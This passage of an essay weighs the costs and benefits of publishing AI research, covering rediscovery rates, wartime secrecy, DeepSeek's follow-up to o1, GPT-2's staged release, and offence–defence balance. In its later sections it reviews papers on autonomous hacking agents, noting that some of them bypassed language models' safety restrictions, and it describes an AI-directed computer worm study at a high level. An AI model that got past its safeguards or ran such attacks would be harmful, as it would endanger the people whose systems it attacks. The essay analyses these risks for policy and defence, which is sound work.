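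*Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter and van der Wouden, 2020) searched papers in that field for new technical words, on the theory that a new word often marks a new idea. According to Clancy, 3,488 new words appeared between 2007 and 2011 and lasted into a later year, and more than one paper introduced 5.6% of them in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more realistic, since some authors introduced the same word in two of their own papers. The study also used citations and shared co-authors to test whether simultaneous papers were independent, and 19 of 22 passed. The test is useful, but it can't detect whether researchers had talked at a conference.

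An older survey gives a similar figure. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anybody had beaten them to a result. Most said it had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy calculates that if they were halfway through on average, rivals beat them on about 2.5% of projects.

If someone else has a 2–3% chance each year of making the same discovery, the chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. So for a paper picked at random, the excuse that somebody else would have done it soon is probably false. But people mostly worry about important papers, and others seem more likely to make important discoveries independently. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and that proteins with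 more than one discoverer went on to earn more citations. If someone else has a 10% chance each year of finding an important idea, the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years falls to 12%.

Ideas whose importance only becomes clear later may have no second discoverer for a long time, because few people look for them. But backpropagation had several discoverers even though its importance was recognized late, so rates of independent discovery across a whole field are a poor guide to any one method.

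### A model of the wait

Suppose ten groups are trying to solve the same problem, and each has about a 10% chance of solving it in any year. One group succeeds and tells nobody. If *n* groups remain and each makes the discovery at a steady rate of *r* = 0.1 a year, the mean wait for a second discovery is 1/(*nr*) years. That is about 13 months if nine groups remain and ten years if only one does. The chance that at least one of them has repeated the discovery within *t* years is 1 − *e^(−nrt)*.

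| Rivals left | Mean wait | Chance within six months | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 5% | 18% |
| 3 | 3 years 4 months | 14% | 45% |
| 9 | 13 months | 36% | 83% |
| 30 | 4 months | 78% | over 99% |

(If we let each group succeed only at the end of a year, the mean wait with nine rivals is about 20 months, because a discovery made in January doesn't count until December.)

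The wait until someone else makes the same discovery depends heavily on the number of rivals, and it can differ substantially from the average. Even with nine rivals, there is a 17% chance that nobody has repeated the discovery after two years. A researcher who says "somebody would have done this within a year or so" may be right about the average, even if nobody else would have made that particular discovery for some time.

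The figures in the table are for discovery, but an author's excuse works only if somebody else would also have published the method. If only three of the nine rivals would publish it, the mean wait for a second publication is three years and four months, even though someone will probably rediscover the method much sooner. This could now happen in AI, because the leading companies may all work out a method and keep it private.

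The model also assumes that the rivals' chances are independent, which they seldom are. If nine groups all lack the same chip, dataset or piece of theory, they have almost no chance of making the discovery until it arrives, and then they all have a good chance. If its arrival raises each group's rate of discovery from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, the mean wait with nine rivals drops from 13 months to less than three. The discovery of fission had this effect in 1939, when several physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of each other. A researcher who has just benefited from someone else's breakthrough should expect rivals to be close behind, while one who used an unusual approach has less reason to expect that.

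### What happens when scientists lose access to results

Rivals build on each other's results, so a paper can speed up the next discovery as well as reveal its own. So far we have left this out by assuming that rivals work at the same pace whether or not anyone publishes. This speedup is hard to measure because authors choose what to publish, but economists have used two wars as something closer to an experiment.

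During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic materials. It cancelled nearly all the outstanding orders at the end of November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to estimate the effect of secrecy. Officials had picked out the more important inventions, so secret patents would have differed from public ones even if secrecy had no effect. Gross therefore checked how the gap between secret and public patents of the same type and year changed for inventions that stayed secret longer.

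Long secrecy did reduce later work. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret for longer. The difference was clearest in patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions, after which other inventors caught up. He found no such effect for firms that worked for the wartime programme, which could sometimes get permission to share secret inventions with suppliers. American patents only began to list earlier work formally in 1947, so the earliest follow-on inventions don't appear in the citation data, but Gross got similar results when he tracked new technical words instead.

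The orders also seem to have kept the inventions hidden. New words from the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the secrecy ended. If outsiders had been independently publishing the same inventions during the war, the words should have spread earlier. This is limited evidence against independent discovery, because anyone who made the same invention and tried to patent it could also have received a secrecy order.

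The First World War cut scientists off from their counterparts in enemy countries. Foreign journals arrived more than a year late, international conferences stopped or excluded the other side, and Allied scientists boycotted Germans and Austrians for years after the armistice. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) that the share of citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately, so scientists probably cited less of the new work because they didn't know about it, not out of patriotism.

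To measure the effect of the lost access, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp with scientists who had relied on research at home. Unlike American biologists, American biochemists had depended heavily on German work, and after 1914 their output in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they allowed for different effects of the war on each field and camp. The two camps' research topics also became less similar, so the scientists did not simply rediscover each other's results.

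This drift could last for decades. In Clancy's account of mathematics during the Cold War, a problem had stumped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with the Soviet Union became easier, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet Soviet results don't seem to have transformed American mathematics as a whole when they arrived, perhaps because the most important ones had already reached the United States or because Americans had found them independently.

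These studies are good evidence that openness speeds up research, but they measure the effect of losing hundreds or thousands of results at once. In the First World War, scientists also lost letters, visits and conferences. An AI laboratory that withholds one paper will usually slow others down far less. The finding about the top 1% suggests an exception for the few papers that matter much more than the rest.

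### How much of AI's progress came from a few papers

AI researchers can measure a method's value by how much computing it saves. One study estimated that better methods cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to work out which methods were responsible.

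Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. This was far short of 22,000, so they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the savings grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

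Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimate that the switch to early transformers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. DeepMind showed that developers with more computing power should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, whereas earlier advice had put too much into size. Everything else they included contributed a factor of 2.6. The savings multiply to about 3,360, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

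Google and DeepMind published both methods in full. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the decision to publish mattered enormously for a handful of papers and hardly at all for most others. But they extrapolated their estimate of 352 from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs many thousands of times larger, so a small error in the trend would change the estimate a lot. They didn't test improvements in training data, which others consider important, and they stopped at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

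A large saving also doesn't show how long it would have taken others to develop an equivalent of the transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the most valuable methods were those that worked best at large scale, but suggests that developers may have found such methods because they were scaling up. If so, the transformer would have been easier to replace, because spending on the largest training runs was growing fast and any company with thousands of chips had a strong reason to look for a design that could use them all at once. Other researchers had also published the basic idea of attention about three years before the 2017 paper, so it was already available to build on.

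Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, and that researchers may need a great deal of computing power to discover how good it is. Vaswani and his colleagues knew they had a better translation system, but they could hardly have known from their experiments how large its advantage would become with more computing power than anyone had yet used. The advantage went mainly to developers with the most chips, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved far more slowly for everyone else.

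### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI's o1 is a good test of what withholding a method achieves, because OpenAI released the model, first as a preview in September 2024, without explaining in detail how to make it. o1 worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think, but it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

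DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model that November. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's preview, it published the finished model, R1, with open weights and a paper describing the method. R1 scored 79.8% on an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a reasoning model on the same day.

The central part of DeepSeek's method is fairly simple. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, and writes a group of attempted solutions. Each attempt earns a reward, *R*, mostly for being correct. The training program then gives each attempt a score of (*R* − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes the model more likely to produce attempts with positive scores and less likely to produce those with negative scores. After many rounds,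 the model learns to write longer chains of reasoning and check its own work without being shown how.

DeepSeek had published this way of scoring attempts in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. It was therefore already on a similar path when o1 was released in September. It also learned from the release that training of this kind was worth a large investment. For both reasons, it would be too quick to conclude that secrecy gained OpenAI only four months.

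DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on their output. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied copying them deliberately. If OpenAI is right, R1 shows that companies can lose part of their lead by selling access to a model, even when they publish nothing about it.

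The events after DeepSeek published are perhaps more informative. Within days, the Berkeley doctoral student Jiayi Pan and colleagues used the method to teach a small open model a number puzzle, and reported a cost of under $30. Other university groups soon reported similar results on school and competition mathematics. None of them had built a rival to R1, which also needed a strong and expensive base model. But OpenAI's secrecy had limited the method to a few well-equipped companies for some months, and students could use it less than a week after DeepSeek's paper came out.

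R1 was a fast case, but open-weight developers have generally been catching up quickly. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. By October 2025 its estimate was about three months on average, and at the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. This lag is a rough guide to how long a company's secrecy protects its lead, but it doesn't measure independent discovery, since it also depends on chips, hiring, published papers and copying from the leaders' models. It also understates how far behind open-weight developers are, because it leaves out models that leading companies have built but not released.

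### Why results that arrive together may not be independent

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate certain polynomials. The problem, a close relative of the more famous question of whether P equals NP, had been open for 47 years. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proofs as independent. 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) reports that they appeared about four hours apart. They share some ideas but differ at key steps.

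The four-hour gap between the releases is weaker evidence than it first appears that somebody else would have made the discovery. Under the model above, even with nine rivals, the chance of a second discovery within four hours of the first is about 1 in 2,400, so something must have brought the two releases together. One company may have had its proof ready and published it when it saw the other's, in which case the four hours measure how quickly a company can post a paper. The discoveries themselves could have been days or months apart.

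Common causes can also bring the discoveries themselves closer together. Both companies' models learned mathematics from largely the same published papers, and both were very capable by that autumn. Bikard explains idea twins similarly: "People have the same ideas because they live in the same world." The proofs can be independent, in that neither team copied the other, and still depend on the same open literature. If mathematicians had kept their earlier results to themselves, both teams might have failed.

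The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, are a more contentious case. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, in these equations, a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force.

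Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the answer affects whether the teams can use the excuse that someone else would soon have made the discovery. If OpenAI had no idea what Buckmaster was doing, the case is a true multiple, and each team could fairly say that the other would soon have had a similar result. If OpenAI started because it had heard that a promising method existed, it would not have been working on the problem at that moment without Buckmaster and Alpöge, so they could not cite OpenAI's work to show that theirs made no difference. Buckmaster and Alpöge had published nothing, so on Buckmaster's account a rumour was enough to prompt a competitor with thousands of agents to start work.

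A rumour of this kind does less for people without such resources, who need the method itself. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster way to multiply very large matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks run. The time needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to some power, which specialists had brought down from 3 to about 2.37 over half a century. OpenAI's method lowered it to 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that outside researchers had re-proved the result by late November. They were working from the published method, so their speed doesn't show how long they would have needed to find it themselves.

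Publication can also speed up rivals many years later. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen showed that when the players of a game share quantum entanglement, their chance of winning many copies of it at once shrinks as the number of copies grows, but he could not show that it shrinks exponentially. That question stayed open until OpenAI's AI produced a proof in 2026. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof begins where his paper left off, then gets past the limits of his approach with techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew.

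About a month before he saw the proof, Yuen had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, which made little progress. The published paper had been public throughout those ten years, so the proof came when it did because AI systems had improved. Twentieth-century rates of rediscovery, and the 10% a year in the model above, are therefore probably too low for problems that the strongest AI systems can now attempt. Only a few companies have those systems, but one of them may still discover a method soon.

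## Whether a published method helps attackers or defenders more

Students were using DeepSeek's training method within a week of its publication. Fraudsters and hackers read published research too, as do the people who try to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe ask which side gains more from a piece of knowledge, and call this the offence–defence balance of knowledge. When they wrote in 2020, AI researchers were taking many of their arguments for openness from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that those arguments work as well for AI.

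### What each side gains

Suppose a researcher publishes a better way to clone voices. How much this helps fraudsters depends partly on whether they would have had the method anyway. Some might have worked it out themselves, and others might have bought or copied it from them. (Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the chance that another researcher would have published the method, because they want a rule for the whole field.) How much it helps also depends on whether fraudsters can use the method. They have to find and understand the paper, and they may still need data, computing power or skills it doesn't supply.

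Banks and telephone companies may also benefit from a published method, but only if they didn't already know about it and can use it. A warning about one hidden weakness among thousands can be very valuable. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, defenders probably know about it already, so another demonstration won't alert them.

Defenders also need a fix. Publication may lead more people to look for one, but some weaknesses are so basic to a system that they can't be removed, and some attacks are too powerful for any defence. Even a good fix does little until people adopt it. A company can change its website's code in an afternoon, but replacing locks or changing how people answer the telephone can take years.

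Knowledge meant for one side can also help the other. Fraudsters may learn how to avoid detection from a paper on detecting cloned voices, and a bank may use a paper on voice cloning to help train a detector.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a method that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

### Who gains from the idea, the code and the trained model

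The least capable attackers can't use a published method, and the most capable might have found it without help. Publication makes the biggest difference to those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who falls in this zone depends on how much the researcher publishes.

The table gives invented figures for a new voice-cloning method. Each is the chance that an attacker has a working program within a year.

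| Attacker | Nothing published | Idea | Idea and code | Idea, code and trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster with no technical skill | 0% | 0% | 5% | 80% |
| Criminal group with programmers | 5% | 10% | 75% | 95% |
| State intelligence agency | 60% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The idea alone raises the agency's chances by 35 percentage points, the group's by 5 and the fraudster's not at all. Adding the code helps the group most, and adding the trained model helps the fraudster most. The agency gains little from either, because its staff can write the code and it can pay for the training.

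The range of attackers who gain from publication can also widen. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea, even the agency would probably not have found it, so the most capable attackers would gain a great deal from publication. An easy-to-use finished program also lets people with no skill carry out attacks.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that AI systems have greatly reduced the skill people need to use or develop hacking tools. Someone who can't understand a technical paper may be able to have an AI agent carry out its method. Withholding a method's code therefore probably stops fewer people from using it than it did in 2020.

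Defenders differ in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers, who could well have made the discovery themselves. Such companies learn little from publication. A small bank has more to learn, but may have nobody who can turn a research paper into a working defence.

### Software flaws, cloned voices and uranium

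People who find a flaw in a computer program often tell its maker privately, allow time for a repair (a patch), and then publish, a practice called responsible disclosure. Some security researchers have preferred full disclosure, which means publishing openly to force the maker to act. Both approaches end in publication, which usually makes sense for software. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

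Publishing security weaknesses can work badly outside computer security. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the locks, building by building. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, although he had followed normal practice in computer security.

A cloned voice is even harder to defend against. In a case reported in 2019, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone to get money from a company. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few people would want to give up. Software might detect the imitation, but someone would have to monitor phone calls, and the software would sometimes flag genuine callers. Defenders have other options, such as requiring a company's staff to call back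 on a known number before making a large payment. But each company has to adopt that rule separately, and it doesn't protect people who get calls at home.

Knowing how to enrich uranium gives a country almost no defence against nuclear attack. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what would have happened if scientists had published the engineering details in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but neither could have protected its own, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help a country build better bunkers. The main qualification is that a country with nuclear weapons may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

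Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI systems can take the place of people, so misuse tends to exploit social habits instead of code. This is convincing for cloned voices and fake text, but less so for AI that finds software flaws, which defenders can patch.

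### GPT-2 and Grover

AI researchers had their first big argument about withholding a model in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Publishing a model or method in steps, with time between them to watch for harm, is called staged release.

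Researchers disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics who study language processing as largely negative, with some saying that OpenAI had no reason to keep the model to itself. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people might misuse the models they release. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one later that year, he accepted that they were dangerous, but said this was why researchers needed access to them.

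A team at the University of Washington made a similar case for Grover, a model it had built to write fake news so that others could study the threat. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, gave three reasons for publishing it in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*:

- Grover could not yet do much damage, because propagandists need articles that stay on message and would have to put in a lot of work to get them.
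- Withholding it would not stop a serious adversary. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, and such people could afford a bigger one.
- Defenders needed the model, because it could tell its own articles from human ones with 92–97% accuracy.

The team was more cautious than this suggests. It published the code and the smaller models, but at first it shared the largest model only with research teams that applied, and it checked each applicant. More than 30 teams received the model this way. Zellers found the checks slow and was uneasy that the team had made up the rules on its own.

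The second reason is the weakest because it considers only the most capable attackers, who have the least to gain from publication, and ignores everybody who lacks $35,000 or the skill to train a model. The third is better, but defenders may not have needed the model itself. In May OpenAI had released samples of text from all four versions of GPT-2, which outsiders could use to train detectors without having the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the final version of OpenAI's report on the release, also found that a detector built on a different kind of model was right about 95% of the time and worked better than one built on a version of GPT-2 of similar size.

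A detector that is right 95% of the time isn't accurate enough to use on its own. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on posts by machines and by people. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it wrongly flags only 990 posts, or about one in eleven of those it flags. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and found that attackers could lower a detector's accuracy by training the language model further on texts they chose.

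### The students who copied GPT-2

The two master's students at Brown University who copied the full model released their version that August, three months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate that the copy cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. Because the students had never worked on language models, they concluded that an overwhelming number of people could do the same.

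But they had built their version on Grover's published code and reused most of its settings, so their success is also evidence of how much published code helps people with moderate skill. They also had $50,000 of free computing from Google, which few fraudsters could get. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also copied GPT-2 but decided not to release his version after discussing it with other researchers.

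By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. These replications show that withholding the weights gave little protection against well-equipped laboratories, although the groups could all read OpenAI's paper and so did not discover the method independently.

### What OpenAI found about misuse

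During the nine months of the release, OpenAI watched websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into unskilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as those working for governments. They found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. Most of these people seemed to know little about the technology, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the discussion.

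In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was reassuring about less skilled attackers but not about governments, whose activities OpenAI could hardly observe. Solaiman and colleagues thought the best-resourced groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but they expected staged release to affect mainly less capable groups.

OpenAI also had evidence that releasing the full model would change little. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that the models had written. The full model's stories scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model and 6.07 for the one below that.

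### How the forecasts look now

Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's report, reviewed the forecasts five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than it had expected. OpenAI also failed to predict the most disruptive use up to then, filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. Clark thinks OpenAI's mistake was imagining what someone as skilled as its own staff would do with the model. Large-scale abuse came only when companies offered interfaces that anybody could use.

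Misuse has become more serious since then. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mainly use language models to speed up familiar work, such as phishing, writing malware and running influence campaigns. They also cite the first documented ransomware attack carried out entirely by a language model, in July 2026, and a case where someone used an openly published agent program to hack Thailand's finance ministry. OpenAI was therefore broadly right in 2019 that misuse would become more serious, but wrong about when.

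Clark suspects that holding back GPT-2 made more people copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is plausible for the Brown students, who said they wanted to show how easy it was to copy, but Nvidia had commercial reasons to train large models anyway. Clark also estimates that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell from as much as $100,000 in 2019 to about $500 in 2024. At that rate, a developer who withholds a model's weights can delay others for a few years at most.

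The staged release of GPT-2 probably prevented little harm, though it also had few drawbacks. OpenAI withheld weights that other laboratories could soon replace, but published what turned out to be more important, the finding that the model improved as it grew. Critics had called GPT-2 harmless because its text was hard to steer, but within months Grover and Salesforce's model let users specify things like an article's headline. Shevlane and Dafoe use this example to argue that researchers should consider where a line of work is heading, since the weaknesses of one model may not last.

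Staged release also works only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### What researchers who build hacking agents report

Researchers now publish AI agents that break into computer systems on their own, usually to help companies test their security. Anyone who obtains such an agent can use it on a system whose owner hasn't agreed to the test. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce such agents and recorded what each reported about the risks.

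Fifty-seven percent of the papers recognised that the work was dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted restricting access, reporting newly found weaknesses, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers as concrete countermeasures. Including general advice, such as hardening systems, raises the figure to 33%. Ninety-one percent described precautions that kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment. These precautions protect the laboratory and its test targets, but not the people a criminal might attack with the same agent.

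Half of the papers came with the agent's code or its attack instructions, while 7% withheld the code or restricted access and gave security as the reason. In 17% of the papers, researchers had bypassed a language model's safety restrictions, and none reported telling the company that made the model. Only two papers warned that better models would make the agent more dangerous, which is a serious omission because such an agent improves whenever someone connects it to a newer model.

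The review covers only what authors wrote, so some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. Most of the papers also predate the ethics rules that the leading security conferences now enforce. Among researchers who released their code, 70% recognised the danger of dual use, compared with 44% of the rest.

The lack of specific advice is partly understandable, because nearly all of these agents use attacks that defenders already know. Only one paper reported a new flaw, which its authors disclosed to the maker. But this makes the balance worse for defenders, who learn little from another demonstration of a familiar attack, while unskilled attackers get a program that carries it out for them. The strongest argument for publishing is that small organisations could use the same agents to test their own systems. Authors who rely on this argument could do more to make their agents useful for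 such testing.

### AI-found software flaws in 2026

AI that looks for software flaws should be the best case for publishing methods, because software makers can patch what it finds. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the public register of software flaws had added more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Microsoft's monthly release for October listed 1,415 flaws, compared with an average of about 100 before June. Attackers were known to have used one of the 1,415.

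*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, makes a broader comparison between the number of flaws that attackers were newly known to have used and the number published in the same period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The share was similar for flaws found by AI, with attackers having used 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck identified, or 1.3%. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI has so far helped people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them.

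However, attackers exploited more flaws than before, even though each new flaw was less likely to be exploited. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, published flaws rose by 45% and exploited ones by 10%, to 495. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026, cited in Greig, 2026), which uses a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. All these counts miss attacks that nobody has noticed.

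Attackers are getting faster as well. Among the flaws they do exploit, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 within a year, according to The Decoder. About 23% of attacks came on or before the day of disclosure, so those attackers probably didn't need the announcement, but the others may have learned from it. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to look for unknown flaws. If so, releasing a patch endangers people who are slow to install it, even though it protects those who install it promptly.

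Developers also have more flaws to repair. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 newly published flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The usual case for disclosure depends on a patch being ready within weeks, which becomes less realistic as the number of reports grows.

Still, the figures mildly support disclosure for software. The number of published flaws doubled, but the number exploited came nowhere near doubling. Security researchers at Cisco Talos also expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. When a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on updated computers. Voice cloning has no similar stock of flaws to fix, so these figures are little help in deciding whether to publish a better cloning method.

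### Publishing the finding but restricting the program

Some researchers try to warn defenders without giving attackers a working tool. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed that AI could direct a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. They tested it on an isolated network and put their discussion of the risks before the introduction.

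The researchers consulted the University of Toronto and informed several Canadian government bodies before they released the paper. They published their main results but left out parts of the design and many details of the program. They also chose not to make the worm better at hiding, because they didn't need this to show the threat was real. Only the research team can access the program for now. They are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access, and plan to make the test environment public so others can evaluate defences in it.

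This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's suggestion to put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those more freely. The test environment is probably more useful to defenders than to attackers, and without the program an unskilled criminal can do little with the paper. A government agency with its own experts could do much more, because it now knows that the approach works and has a general description of it. Guan and colleagues could not have warned the public without revealing that much. They judged that defenders needed evidence in order to prepare, which is reasonable if the warning reaches people who were not already expecting such a worm.

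The restrictions may not work for long. Other researchers are building similar agents, and half of the papers in Happe and Cito's review came with code or attack instructions. If one of those groups publishes a comparable program, keeping this one private will only have given defenders more time to prepare. That time helps only if they use it, and they can start now only because Guan and colleagues published the warning.

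## The case for publishing

Guan and colleagues published their findings on AI-directed worms mainly to help defenders prepare. Researchers also give four reasons for publishing that have little to do with attackers and defenders: outsiders can find errors and dangers only in work they can see, secrecy leaves power with a few companies or governments, safety researchers need access to current methods, and people lose out when benefits arrive late. All four are good reasons, but some support something less than full publication.

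### Errors that developers miss

In March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. A day later, Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, was asked about its earlier openness in an interview for Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* (2023). "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he said. He expected AI to become so powerful that open-sourcing it would be a bad idea, and he thought everyone would see this within a few years.

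Critics answered that secrecy would make the model's faults harder to find and fix. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said people need to know what a model learned from to predict where it will fail. He compared this to distrusting a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a right to keep its secrets, but asked how ethical researchers were supposed to suggest solutions when the model went wrong. Sutskever agreed that this argument had "merit", and that the more people studied the models, the more they would learn about them.

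In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests why outsiders might help more with safety than with performance. He points out that developers get plenty of objective feedback about what a system can do, because it either solves a problem or doesn't. They get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves about safety for longer. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism.

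However, publishing work doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for about two years although anyone could read the code. Outsiders can also check a good deal without full publication. They can test a model by using it, and a company can show its training data to a few investigators in confidence. OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to its systems to allow this kind of outside checking. The argument from scrutiny therefore supports letting competent outsiders examine the work and report what they find, which doesn't require publishing it. This only helps if the company can't stop them from reporting bad news.

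### What evaluators may publish

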